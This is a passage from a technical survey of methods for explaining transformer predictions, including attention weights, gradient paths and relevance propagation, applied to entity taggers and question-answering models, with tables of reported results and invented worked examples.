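In the toy head with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the three values projected on the target are 0, 4 and −0.5, and their weighted average is 0.5. The sensitivities are therefore −0.1 for "Jordan", 0.7 for "scored" and −0.6 for "twice". Although the value of "Jordan" has no effect on the target, more attention to it would slightly reduce the head's contribution to the target, because some of that attention would come from "scored". Gradient × attention gave "Jordan" zero because it treats each weight as adjustable on its own.

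For a tagger, LTP could start at "Jordan" with the output weights for "person" minus those for "place". Each step is linear in the target vector once the model's activations are fixed, so LTP can explain the difference between two labels without an extra run. Jantsch and colleagues tested LTP only on next-word prediction.

Their main comparison used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual prompts (the Known 1000 dataset), questions about passages (SQuAD 2.0, with answers of one or two words) and short film reviews (IMDb). In one test they replaced the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens with zeros, and in the other they kept only those tokens. The table gives the area under the probability curve for keeping the tokens minus the area for removing them, so higher is better.

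| Method | Factual prompts | SQuAD 2.0 | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Mean attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Gradient × input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

LTP has the best total on all three, with a large lead on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. On SQuAD, mean attention comes within three points of LTP. Raw attention is slightly better than LTP at finding tokens whose removal hurts the prediction, both on SQuAD (17.1 for mean attention against 17.7 for LTP, where lower is better) and on factual prompts (5.3 for last-layer attention against 5.8). LTP still has the higher total on these two because it is better at choosing tokens that can support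 the answer by themselves.

The ranking of methods also varied across models. With Llama 2, mean attention beat LTP on film reviews, 31.9 to 26.3, and with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, DePass beat LTP on factual prompts, 20.5 to 15.8. The comparison leaves out AttnLRP, the source of LTP's softmax rule, so the results can't show how much LTP improves on it.

One of their experiments tests whether credit should pass through the attention weights. On film reviews, LTP's total was 28.4 when attention credit followed only the values, 38.3 when half of it went through queries and keys, and 6.8 when all of it did. The content that heads move therefore seems to matter more for this task than how they choose it, but ignoring that choice loses information.

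LTP's scores are more reliable as a ranking than as shares of the logit. On 200 factual prompts, Jantsch and colleagues found a normalised gap of 0.73 between the total of the scores and the target logit, which is large, though smaller than the 1.01 for gradient × input. They also compared LTP with activation patching, which replaces part of the model's computation and measures the effect. On sentences like the one about Eleanor and Deanna, the two methods' scores for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same.

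### Diagnosing mistakes in large models

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, the study of model mistakes described earlier, used AttnLRP for its contrastive explanations. In each contrast, the wrong token was the first one where the response went wrong. Four language models proposed this token, and people checked the proposals. Substituting the alternative token had to correct the response, and the model being explained had to prefer the wrong token by more than 1 logit.

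Only a minority of mistakes met these conditions, from 17.0% on GAIA2 (tasks for AI agents) to 40.7% on MATH. The others usually failed to meet them because no single token would have corrected the response. The findings therefore apply to mistakes that depend on one token, made by small Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters.

In one example, a user asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas, and the model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. AttnLRP and CP-LRP gave high importance to the words that stated the rule, such as "not allowed" and "commas". Plain gradients gave more importance to "Japan" and "Shakespearean".

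The study also tested the methods on 60 wrong predictions by masking the highest-ranked tokens until the model's top prediction changed.

| Method | Mistakes where the wrong token lost first place | Average tokens masked |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 100% | 1.7 |
| CP-LRP | 100% | 2.0 |
| Gradient | 96.7% | 3.7 |

AttnLRP found tokens that the mistakes depended on, and needed fewer than half as many as gradients did. But removing the error in this sense doesn't mean the model then gave the right answer. The comparison also has no random ranking, which would show how often masking two random tokens changes a wrong choice. CP-LRP did almost as well without propagating relevance through the attention weights, so this experiment supports AttnLRP's softmax rule less than the film review experiment does.

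Interpreting the heat maps was harder than computing them. Two annotators judged whether a heat map or graph explained the model's mistake. Before they agreed on definitions, their answers matched in 71% of cases on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 50% on MATH and 47% on EvalPlus (programming problems). After discussion, they agreed on 88% of 34 EvalPlus cases.

The study then gave larger Qwen3 models the same IFEval prompts. When a larger model avoided the mistake, its total relevance was negative, meaning that it favoured the better token. This is nearly automatic, because the scores roughly follow the logit difference, which is also negative in such cases. The change in the words stating the instruction is more informative. They had no negative relevance in the smallest model but clearly negative relevance in the larger ones, so the larger models seem to have made more use of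 the instruction.

### Which route the gradient takes

Gradients can also show how a word's influence travels through the network. By the chain rule, the gradient of the target score with respect to an input word is a sum over all paths between them, where each path contributes the product of the gradients along its steps. At each layer, a path either stays at its position through the residual (skip) connection or goes through an attention head.

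Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, searched step by step for the most influential paths. They studied verb agreement and reflexive pronouns in a 6-layer BERT and sentiment in BERT-base. Across all tasks, skip connections made up 75.4% of the nodes on the paths they found, about three times as many as attention heads. This is a percentage of nodes on the selected paths, not of the total gradient that bypassed attention.

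For a masked verb, the target score was the logit of the correct form minus the logit of the wrong form. The subject usually had a positive influence, and a distracting noun between subject and verb had a negative one. Paths chosen by attention weight alone didn't separate these two influences. With a plural subject, the word "that" helped to mark the clause, but with a singular subject its influence took the same path as the subject's, as if BERT had processed it as a singular pronoun.

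The search by Lu and colleagues can miss the best path. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) shows how to compute that path exactly. Where paths meet at a node, the method keeps only the largest gradient instead of adding them as ordinary backpropagation does, which leaves the single path with the highest gradient. Du and colleagues applied it to 670 sentences with a masked verb, again with a 6-layer BERT.

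For the subject, the top path ran mostly through skip connections in the first five layers and entirely through attention in the last. It had to use attention in the last layer because the subject's final vector doesn't feed into the prediction at the mask, and only attention carries information between positions. But the result does show that the path tends to move from the subject to the mask late. In the last layer, 76% of the top-path gradient for the subject went through the keys, so a small change to the subject would affect the verb mainly by changing how much attention the mask gives to the subject, and less by changing the content that the attention moves.

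This is a concern for methods that hold attention weights fixed, including CP-LRP and DecompX. One path may carry only a small part of the total gradient, and choosing the largest positive value ignores paths that lower the score.

### The cost of one explanation

The table compares the number of passes needed to explain one prediction in a text of $n$ tokens. The figures for attention attribution assume 12 layers and 20 steps per layer.

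| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, rollout | 1 | 0 |
| Removing each token in turn | $n+1$ | 0 |
| Gradient × attention, AttCAT | 1 | 1 |
| Chefer and colleagues' simpler method | 1 | 1 |
| Chefer and colleagues' earlier method | 1 | 2 (gradients and relevance) |
| Attention attribution | about 240 | 240 |
| AttnLRP, LTP | 1 | 1 |

AttnLRP can be computed as gradient × input with modified gradient rules for products, normalisation steps and activation functions, so it needs only one backward pass. Chefer and colleagues' earlier method requires special code for every type of layer, but their simpler one needs only the attention weights and their gradients.

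LTP's speed matters most for long texts. On the SQuAD passages with Llama 3.1, LTP took 129 seconds and DePass took 5,452, and both used about the same amount of memory.

The gradient methods take more computation to explain every label in a sentence because they need a new backward pass for each target score, while rollout gives all the rows after one forward pass. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* processed targets in batches to save time. With Qwen3-0.6B and a 252-token text, batches of 16 cut the time by 93% but used almost 16 times as much memory. With 1,508 tokens, they cut the time by only 45%.

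## Explaining the label of a named entity

A tagger labels each word separately, but a user usually wants to know why it labelled a whole name as a person. An explanation therefore has to treat the name as one unit. It also has to separate the name's contribution, which is often the largest, from that of the surrounding words.

### The steps for one label

1. Choose the name and a rival label. For a mistake the rival is the correct label, and otherwise it is usually the runner-up.
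2. At each word of the name, subtract the rival's logit from the predicted label's logit, and add up the differences to get the target score. If the tagger splits a word into pieces, use the piece whose vector determines the label (the first piece in BERT).
3. Compute a signed attribution for every token, for example with DecompX, AttnLRP or integrated gradients.
4. Add up the scores of pieces that belong to the same word.
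5. Add up the scores of all the words in the name and report this total separately.
6. Rank the other words, mask the top ones while leaving the name in place, and check that the target score falls.

Adding up the scores of a word's pieces makes sense for signed contributions and attention weights. It works badly for gradient lengths, which are always positive, so a word split into five pieces tends to outrank a word with a single piece. When masking, the user should hide all the pieces of a word together, because any left visible may reveal the word.

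Neither rollout nor the simpler method from Chefer and colleagues can provide the total in step 5, because the name's score depends largely on the fixed amount they add for the residual connection. Masking estimates the total more directly. The table continues the invented example in which the tagger narrowly preferred "person" to "place" for "Jordan".

| Input | Person minus place |
|---|---|
| "Jordan scored twice" | 0.5 |
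| Only "Jordan" visible | −0.8 |
| Only "scored twice" visible | 1.2 |
| Everything masked | 0.1 |

Adding the name lowers the score by 0.9 if the context is hidden and by 0.7 if it is visible, so the name's average contribution is −0.8. The context's average contribution, calculated the same way, is 1.2. These averages are Shapley values with the name and the context as the two players. "Jordan" by itself suggests a place, but the context outweighs it. A heat map without signs would show "Jordan" in a strong colour, wrongly suggesting that the name raises the score.

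### How much taggers rely on the name

Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, compared taggers given only the word to be labelled, only its context, or both. Some were recurrent models and simpler classifiers built on GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, and the others were versions of BERT. The table gives their F1 scores. The taggers in the Wikipedia column were trained on CoNLL-2003.

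| Tagger | CoNLL-2003 (news) | Wikipedia | MUC-6 (news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, word and context | 91.0 | 63.6 | 90.9 |
| Recurrent, context only | 59.8 | 30.2 | 61.1 |
| Classifier on the word's vector only | 77.2 | 53.4 | 73.4 |
| BERT, word and context | 92.5 | 75.2 | 96.7 |
| BERT, word only | 80.3 | 58.0 | 76.5 |
| BERT, context only | 51.6 | 52.2 | 73.5 |

The word alone predicted the label better than the context alone in every comparison. Even a lookup table that gave each word its most frequent label in the training data beat the recurrent context-only tagger on all three datasets. This is partly because 64.6% of the entity words in the CoNLL test set also occur in its training set. The overlap is only 41.6% for the Wikipedia text, where removing the word hurt BERT's performance much less.

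The BERT comparison is somewhat unfair to both the word-only and the context-only versions. The word-only version was trained on single words, while the context-only version was the ordinary tagger, tested on sentences containing a placeholder it had never seen in training. The placeholder also replaced ordinary words, and the tagger probably took many of these for names, since its precision on CoNLL was 43.1%, compared with a recall of 64.1%. But Agarwal and colleagues hid only one word at a time. When "Nicholas" was hidden, "Romanov" was still visible and counted as context, which makes context look more useful than it is. To explain a label, it is better to mask the whole name.

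Some of the useful context was specific to the datasets. About 32% of the organisations in the CoNLL test set appear in sports results such as "France 0 Italy 1", and 35% of the people in the MUC-6 test set follow a title such as "Mr.". A faithful explanation of why a tagger labelled "France" an organisation might therefore highlight the digits, which would puzzle a reader who didn't know the data.

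Agarwal and colleagues also trained a recurrent tagger with two gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the word's vector and the context's vector before the model adds the two vectors. For entities, the average context gate was 0.906 whether the label was right or wrong, but the word gate was 0.831 for right labels and 0.651 for wrong ones. They conclude that the tagger relies too much on the word. The gates are weaker evidence for this than the F1 scores because a gate, like an attention weight, doesn't show the length of the vector it multiplies or which label that vector supports.

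### What people can infer from context

Limited use of context would be a fault only if the context contained the answer. To check whether it did, Agarwal and colleagues hid the target word in each sentence and asked three people per sentence to name the word's type. The majority answer was correct for 85% of the 20 examples that the recurrent context-only tagger had got right. For the 200 examples it had got wrong, the majority answer was correct for 23.5% and wrong for 55.5%, and the other 21% had no majority. When people saw only the word from each of these 200 examples, they were right on 66%.

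The context often doesn't determine an entity's type, or it suggests the wrong one. In a sentence about footballers, for instance, both the people and the tagger guessed that the hidden word between two players' names was a person's name, but it was "and".

BERT didn't use the same clues as people. With the word hidden, it was right on 49.3% of the examples where people had failed. This is another reason not to test faithfulness against words that people mark as evidence. *TriggerNER* (2020) provides such markings, called entity triggers. A trigger is a group of words in a sentence that helps explain why a name has its type. Triggers are useful for measuring plausibility.

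BERT could have made better use of the evidence available to it. If someone who knew the answers had picked the better of the word-only and context-only predictions for each Wikipedia example, the F1 score would have been 86.8, compared with 75.2 for the full tagger. This test is generous because it allows two guesses per word. But it suggests that when a tagger makes a mistake, it may help to check the name and the context separately, since evidence for the correct label in one may be outweighed by the other.

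### Black-box methods for taggers

LIME is designed for a model with one output per text. In *xDBTagger*, Usta, Karakayali and Ulusoy (2022) adapted it for a system that turns questions into database queries. The system first tags each word with the part of the database it refers to, which is similar to tagging entities. Its tagger is a recurrent network that ends in a conditional random field (CRF), a layer that scores neighbouring labels together.

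Their wrapper gives LIME only the tagger's outputs for one selected word. LIME then explains that word's label as it would explain the label of a whole text. The wrapper repeats this for every word except those labeled O, which it skips to save time.

In the question "Who is the director of the series House of Cards produced by Netflix?", the tagger labelled "House" as part of a series title, and "series" got the highest positive score. For "Netflix", labelled as a company name, the highest score went to "Netflix" itself. Both results look sensible, but Usta and colleagues evaluated the accuracy of the tags and database queries, not the faithfulness of the explanations. The method also explains "House", "of" and "Cards" separately, although the user sees one title. When applying LIME to a tagger, it is better to mask words than to delete them, because deletion can move or remove the target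 word.

Güngör, Güngör and Uskudarli (2020), in *EXSEQREG*, solved the problem of separate explanations by explaining a region, which for entity recognition means the whole name. The method adds up the tagger's word scores for each way of labelling the region as a single entity, and turns the totals into probabilities. If $S_k$ is the total for entity type $k$, then

$$p(k)=\frac{\exp(S_k)}{\sum_{k'}\exp(S_{k'})}.$$

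EXSEQREG then removes one feature at a time from the region, records the changes in probability, and fits a linear model to them. It marks a removed feature with −1, one that was never present with 0, and one that remains with 1, whereas ordinary LIME uses 0 for both removed features and those that were never present.

Güngör and colleagues applied this to recurrent taggers for Turkish and Finnish, two languages that express much of their grammar through word endings. The features were grammatical properties such as case and number, so the explanations cover the form of the name but not the surrounding words. For Finnish place names, five of the seven features with the highest average importance were cases, including those that mean "in", "out of" and "into". For Turkish, the proper-noun marker ranked first for people, places and organisations.

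The EXSEQREG paper compares the ten features its method ranked most important for each of five Finnish entity types with the rules of a tagger written by linguists. Overall, 45% of these features also appeared in the rules for the same type, with 100% for places but 12.5% for times. These percentages measure agreement with linguists, and a neural tagger may have learned something else.

A test that came closer to measuring faithfulness gave evidence against the method. Güngör and colleagues removed the two top-ranked features for Finnish places from the data, one at a time, and retrained the tagger after each removal. They did the same for eight features from the middle of the ranking. The F1 score for places was on average 1.3 points lower after removing a middle-ranked feature than after removing the first of the top features, and 1.1 points lower than after removing the second. They suggest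 that other features can replace common features but not rare ones. This is plausible, and the same redundancy complicates other retraining tests, but two training runs per feature are too few to tell whether it is the right explanation.

For evidence in the surrounding words, the closest match to the steps above is a method from Lee, Selvam and colleagues (2021), in *AutoTriggER*. Its target score is the average probability of the correct labels over the words of a name $e$:

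$$s(x,e)=\frac{1}{|e|}\sum_{j\in e}P(y_j\mid x).$$

A parser splits the sentence into phrases, and the method discards every phrase that contains the name. It replaces each remaining phrase with padding and measures how far $s$ falls. So that the result doesn't depend on one wording, the method repeats the measurement with 20 versions of the sentence in which a language model has rewritten the words around the phrase. For example, in a sentence about whether Cary Moon would be the next mayor of Seattle, it would also score "the next mayor" in versions that mention other cities.

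Lee and colleagues used the top phrases to train new taggers on news and biomedical text. F1 rose by about 0.5 points on average with all the training data, and by more than 3 points with only 50 to 200 training examples. The phrases contain useful information about entity types, but the improvement doesn't show that the original tagger relied on them. The target is the correct label, so a user who wants to explain a mistake would have to replace it with the label the tagger predicted.

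### Attention maps of entity taggers

In *End-to-end Named Entity Recognition and Relation Extraction Using Pre-trained Language Models*, Giorgi, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained BERT to find entities and the relations between them. They then plotted attention weights for the sentence "Ruby fatally shot Oswald two days after Kennedy was assassinated". Among the selected heads, one attended to the next word, one to the previous word, one to the word itself and one to the end of the sentence.

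In the previous-word head, the row for "Oswald" points to whatever word comes before it. Here that word is "shot", which looks like good evidence for a person. If the sentence said "shot young Oswald", most of the weight should move to "young", although "shot" would be just as informative. Giorgi and colleagues note that earlier work had found the same four patterns in BERT before any training on a specific task. For example, *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) describes heads that attend to fixed positions relative to each word. Such heads may help bring evidence to a name, but their presence can't explain why the tagger chose one label over another. The plots also leave out BERT's special tokens, so they don't show how much attention went to those.

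*A hybrid deep-learning approach for complex biochemical named entity recognition* (2020) draws a stronger conclusion from similar plots of attention heads for a few words, that BERT attends more to meaningful entities and less to unimportant words. Yet one of its examples, the word "systematic", attends strongly to "has" and "years". A few plots can't support a general claim in either direction when there are so many heads to choose from.

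*OpenTag* (2018) adds a single attention layer to a recurrent tagger for product descriptions and uses the attention weights to explain the tags. There is only one attention table to inspect, so there is no need to choose a head. However, the recurrent network has already mixed information from different words before the attention layer.

Agarwal and colleagues tried to use BERT's attention to separate the importance of the name from that of its context. For each, they took the largest or the average weight over all heads and word pieces. The values for name and context were similar in every case, even though their F1 scores show that the two often differ in importance.

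### The missing faithfulness test

No published experiment appears to directly test whether attention weights faithfully explain an entity tagger's labels, in biomedical text or elsewhere. In *DeformAr*, a thesis comparing Arabic and English taggers, Younes (2025) notes that entity recognition has received little interpretability research and that most interpretability methods were designed for text classification. The closest evidence comes from the masked-verb experiments described earlier, but in those the model must use context because the verb is hidden, whereas a tagger can see the name it labels.

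A suitable experiment would fine-tune BERT on CoNLL-2003 and a biomedical version of BERT on a dataset of drugs and diseases. For each name, it would rank the context words by last-layer attention, rollout, a vector decomposition, a gradient method and integrated gradients. It would then measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency by removing only context words, with the predicted label's score minus the runner-up's as the target.

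The comparison should include a ranking by distance from the name, because many heads attend to neighbouring words, which often do contain the evidence. If attention did no better than distance, the weights would add nothing to the simple rule of choosing the nearest words. The experiment should also report separate results for names whose label changes when the context is masked. A tagger recognises many names without their context, and for those names every ranking of the context will appear equally useless.

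City names that also refer to sports teams would make good test cases. In CoNLL-2003, "Philadelphia" is usually labelled as an organisation because it refers to a team, but in some sentences such names are labelled as places. Swapping the contexts would show which words change the label.

### Split names, linked labels and "no entity"

If a user explains each word of "Michael Jordan" separately, "Michael" will often be the best evidence for the label on "Jordan". That is correct but not very informative, so it is usually better to treat the name as one unit. The exception is when the tagger puts the boundary in the wrong place. If it labels both words B-PER, it has marked two people instead of one, and the useful question is why "Jordan" got B-PER instead of I-PER, with "Michael" treated as context. Contrasting person with place would not explain this error, because the tagger got the type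 right.

A second difficulty arises when labels depend on each other. This doesn't affect taggers with a softmax output layer, which, as *Win-Win Cooperation* (2022) notes, label each word independently. But a CRF gives a whole sequence of labels $Y$ the score

$$s(Y)=\sum_i G_{i,y_i}+\sum_i A_{y_i,y_{i+1}},$$

where $G_{i,y_i}$ is the score of label $y_i$ at word $i$ and $A$ contains a learned score for each pair of neighbouring labels. Suppose the separate scores favour organisation, organisation and place for three successive words. The CRF may label the third word an organisation too, and an explanation of that word's own scores would then explain a label the tagger didn't choose. A better target is the score of the best sequence that labels the name as an organisation minus the score of the best sequence that labels it as a place. EXSEQREG goes part of the way by scoring the whole name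 together, but it uses only the word scores $G$, so it leaves out the influence of labels outside the name.

The "no entity" label (O) needs explaining mainly when a tagger misses a name. Younes found that this was the Arabic tagger's most common mistake on miscellaneous entities (those that are not people, places or organisations), while the English tagger more often labelled ordinary words as miscellaneous. A method that skips words labelled O, as the xDBTagger wrapper does, can't explain a missed name. The user has to mark the name by hand and set the target to the expected label's score minus the score for O.

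The resulting scores can be hard to interpret, because a tagger may choose O for lack of evidence. In "Jordan was mentioned", no word is strong evidence against a person, and the scores cover only the words present, so they can't include a verb that would have helped. Adding evidence is then more informative than removing it. If replacing "was mentioned" with "scored twice" makes the tagger recognise the name, the original context was too weak; otherwise, the problem is more likely to be the name itself.

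## Explaining answer spans in reading comprehension

A model that marks answers in a passage chooses among positions, so adding a sentence can change its answer even if the evidence for the original answer stays the same. Suppose the question is "Who scored twice?" and the passage is "Jordan scored twice. Kim scored once." If the start scores are 4 at "Jordan", 1 at "Kim" and very low elsewhere, the probability that the answer starts at "Jordan" is about 0.95. If the first word of an added sentence has a start score of 5, the answer will start there instead, even though the score at "Jordan" is still 4.

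An explanation of the original prediction can't include a sentence that wasn't in the passage. At best it can show a weakness, such as a start score that depends on "who scored" but not on "twice".

### Start, end or both

Whether to explain the start score, the end score or both depends on which part of the answer span the model got wrong. If the model picks "Kim" when the correct answer is "Jordan", both are wrong, and the target is the sum of the start and end scores for "Kim" minus the same sum for "Jordan". If it picks "Jordan scored", only the end is wrong, so the target is the end score at "scored" minus the end score at "Jordan".

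In the Captum tutorial's example, the answer runs from "to" to "kinds". The tutorial breaks down the scores for the start and end predictions by layer. For the start, the score of the question word "what" rises up to the tenth layer and then falls somewhat, while the score of "to" rises most in the last two layers. For the end, "kinds" and "humans" stand out in the last two layers. The tutorial also compares the raw attention weights in the last layer with scores for their effect on the start prediction. The raw weights are largest for attention to SEP and from each token to itself, but neither pattern appears in the scores.

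Some of the links with high scores are suspicious, though. Several heads in the last layer show a strong link between "what" and "it", although in that layer only the attention row for "to" can affect the start score at "to". This is probably because the tutorial's code takes the highest start score at each step between the baseline and the real text, wherever it occurs, so part of the explanation may concern a different position. It is safer to explain the score at the same position throughout, using the one the model chose for the real text.

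### Links between question words and passage words

In the example, the word "twice" in the question matters because it matches "twice" in the passage. The table gives invented values for the "Jordan" score minus the "Kim" score in two models. This difference depends on the match in the first model, while each word contributes to it separately in the second.

| Visible copies of "twice" | Model that needs the match | Model that adds separate evidence |
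|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Question only | 0 | 1 |
| Passage only | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Shapley values give each copy a score of 1 in both models, so a list of token scores doesn't distinguish the models. The difference appears only in the interaction, which is the model's score with both copies, minus its two scores with one copy, plus its score with neither. The interaction is 2 for the first model and 0 for the second.

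*Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (Ye, Nair and Durrett, 2021) argues that pairwise explanations, which score links between tokens, suit reading comprehension better than explanations that score single tokens.

### What happens in each layer

van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, studied hidden vectors instead of attention weights. They fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several paragraphs) and bAbI. They then projected each layer's vectors onto two dimensions to see which tokens were close together. They describe four stages, which overlap:

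1. In the early layers, words group by topic. For the question "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?", words about schools form one group and countries another.
2. In the middle layers, words group by their relations in the passage, so "detention" joins the schools and countries that use it.
3. The question's words then move close to the sentence that contains the answer.
4. In the last layers, the answer, "detention", separates from everything else.

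They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read particular information from each layer. The probes could recognise entity types in earlier layers, and they were best at telling relevant sentences from irrelevant ones in the higher layers.

The plots can help diagnose mistakes. In one case the model wrongly answered "lectures", and the question's words had already moved close to the wrong sentence in an early layer. When the model had little confidence in a wrong answer, most tokens stayed in a single cluster and the usual stages didn't appear. But the plots are two-dimensional and show selected examples, and a successful probe shows only that a layer contains some information, not that the model used it for the answer.

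In *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020) measured how much each layer's vectors contributed to the prediction. They applied integrated gradients, one layer at a time, to the joint probability of the answer's start and end, and looked at the five passage words with the highest scores. The table shows what share of these words fell into each category on SQuAD and on DuoRC, which has longer passages.

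| Type of word | SQuAD, first layer | SQuAD, last layer | DuoRC, first layer | DuoRC, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the answer | 27.0% | 34.6% | 35.1% | 44.4% |
| Also in the question | 22.9% | 12.0% | 17.9% | 6.0% |
| Within five words of the answer | 9.5% | 13.7% | 27.5% | 33.7% |

The shift from question words to the answer fits the stages that van Aken and colleagues describe, but part of it is unavoidable. Near the output, few layers remain in which other words can still affect the vectors at the answer, so more of the attribution has to go to the answer itself.

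The same applies to a student seminar report by Arkhangelskaia and Dutta (2019), *Whatcha lookin' at?*, which used DeepLIFT with the predicted start and end words as targets. For the question "when did beyonce start becoming popular?", the highest scores moved across the layers from separators to punctuation, then to words related to the question, and finally to the answer, "late 1990s". The scores for "Beyonce" were high up to layer 4, dropped in layer 5 and rose again near the end. Arkhangelskaia and Dutta call these scores attention, but the scores are contributions to the output. The detailed findings come from this one example.

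Ramnath and colleagues were puzzled by BERT's results on SQuAD questions that ask for a number. The share of the passage's numbers that ranked among the top five words rose from 5.6% in the first layer to 15.5% in the last, yet BERT got 87% of these questions exactly right. The choice of target and score may explain this. A high start score at a rival number lowers the probability of the correct one, so rival numbers affect the target. They measured the length of each word's integrated gradient, which removes the sign, so evidence against the answer counted the same as evidence for it.

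In this task, removing words can also leave an explanation that contains little more than the answer. For the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", a search for the smallest text that preserves the prediction keeps little more than "Stanford University". Given only those words, the model has almost nothing else to choose. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull et al., 2020) calls this hindsight bias: a word may be unnecessary once the answer is known, even though the model used it to find the answer. Ordinary sufficiency tests have the same flaw, since any explanation that highlights the answer span will score well.

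Their method, DiffMask, trains a small classifier at each layer to predict, from the hidden vectors up to that layer, which input tokens can be masked. Training rewards masking as many tokens as possible while keeping the model's output nearly unchanged. In the 24-layer BERT-large, DiffMask usually kept question tokens for more layers than passage tokens. It took 13 to 16 layers to discard "Santa Clara Marriott", another candidate place in the Broncos passage. When the model's answer was wrong, DiffMask still kept the words of the correct answer about 60% of the time, which suggests that the correct answer often remained a strong candidate. Like probes, though, the classifiers may detect information that the model doesn't use.

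### Disabling zones of attention

In *Multilingual Multi-Aspect Explainability Analyses on Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested which connections between question and passage BERT needs. They divided its attention table into four zones and disabled one zone at a time in every layer by setting its scores to −10,000 before the softmax. In the "passage to question" zone, passage positions attend to question positions, so content moves from the question into the passage.

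The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over five training runs. CMRC 2018 is a Chinese dataset. In the "retrained" columns, the zone was also missing during training, so the model could adapt.

| Disabled zone | SQuAD, retrained | SQuAD, finished model | CMRC, retrained | CMRC, finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | 80.7 | 63.8 | 63.8 |
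| Question to question | 76.4 | 40.5 | 60.1 | 27.1 |
| Question to passage | 79.9 | 77.5 | 64.5 | 56.4 |
| Passage to question | 12.8 | 4.4 | 15.1 | 1.6 |
| Passage to passage | 34.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 | 28.6 |

Removing attention from passage to question severely hurt performance, while removing the reverse direction had little effect on SQuAD. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the passage being longer than the question, so more positions lose access to the other text. A more basic reason is that the model computes the start and end scores for an answer at passage positions. If those positions can't attend to the question, the model has to choose an answer with almost no information about the question. *Investigating the Effects of Sparse Attention on Cross-Encoders* (2023) proposes a similar asymmetry for models that rank documents for a search query. Its document tokens can attend to the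 query, but its query tokens can't attend to the document, on the hypothesis that one direction is enough.

Cui and colleagues also removed only the ten largest weights in each zone. On SQuAD, the score fell to 45.8 for passage to question but only to 78.4 for passage to passage, although the model can't work without the passage-to-passage zone. That zone contains far more weights, so ten of them are a smaller share. But a weight's size was also a better guide to its importance in the passage-to-question zone. When they removed one weight at a time on SQuAD, the correlation between its rank and the remaining score was 0.77 for passage to question and 0.53 for passage to passage. The weights from the answer's position to the question's words are therefore the better place to start for a quick look at raw attention.

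The last layer is a poor place to look for an explanation of an answer span. In *Visualizing attention zones in machine reading comprehension models*, Cui, Zhang and Liu (2022) report SQuAD scores after disabling one attention zone in a single layer. Disabling the passage-to-question zone in layer 12 didn't lower the score. The largest drop came from layer 11, where the score fell to 72.2, averaged over five runs. Disabling the zone in every layer lowered the score by 76 points, so the layers can largely replace one another, and an explanation based on any one of them may miss most of the evidence. A single training run gave 76.4 for layer 11, four points above the average, so results from one model need some caution.

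These experiments measure average effects over thousands of questions. The same test can help explain a single answer if the user disables a zone and records how much the chosen span's score changes relative to a rival span's. Some of that change may occur because the softmax moves the lost weight to other positions. Value Zeroing avoids this redistribution.

### Attention attribution, one layer at a time

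Ye and colleagues needed scores for individual links, so they adapted attention attribution. They describe the original method as scaling the weights of all layers at once. Their version scales one layer's weights and lets the model compute the others as usual, which is the calculation in the formula for $\text{Attr}(A)$ given earlier. They apply it to the weights $A_l$ of each layer $l$ in turn, then add up the results over all layers and heads $h$ to score the link between positions $i$ and $j$:

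$$s_{ij}=\sum_l\sum_h\text{Attr}(A_l)_{hij}.$$

Changing all layers together distorts the gradients because the weights in higher layers depend on the lower layers. Suppose a link in layer 1 has a weight of 0.6 and carries information from the question's "twice" to the passage's "twice". This causes "Jordan" to attend to the passage's "twice" in layer 2, with a weight that always equals that of the first link. The target score is 2 times the second weight, or 1.2. If the calculation sets both weights independently, changing the first no longer affects the second, so the first link gets a score of 0 and the second gets 1.2. If it changes only layer 1, the second weight changes too, and the first link gets 1.2.

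The second link also gets 1.2 when the calculation changes only layer 2, so the two scores add up to 2.4, double the target score. Because adding scores across layers can count the same evidence more than once, the scores are better suited to ranking links than to dividing up the target score.

### Predicting how the model will behave on edited inputs

Ye and colleagues then tested whether an explanation of one prediction can show how the model will respond to realistic edits to the text. In one example, a RoBERTa model correctly answered "yes" when asked whether two films were both documentaries. Integrated gradients and DiffMask highlighted the word "documentary" for both films, as if the model had compared them. But the model still answered "yes" when Ye and colleagues replaced either word or both with "romance", so the two explanations were misleading, though plausible.

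For each question, the test condenses the explanation into a single number and predicts the model's behaviour from whether that number is above a threshold. Ye and colleagues used three kinds of question:

- **Yes-no comparisons** (50 questions, 200 inputs). The edits swap the properties that the question compares, such as nationalities. The number is the total importance of the words for those properties, and a high value predicts that the answer will change.
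- **Bridge questions** (50 questions, 150 inputs). One question asks for the fight song of the university whose main campus is in Lawrence, Kansas. The edits add a sentence that fits only the main part of the question, such as one about the University of Texas's fight song. The number is the main part's share of the whole question's importance, and a high value predicts that the model will be fooled.
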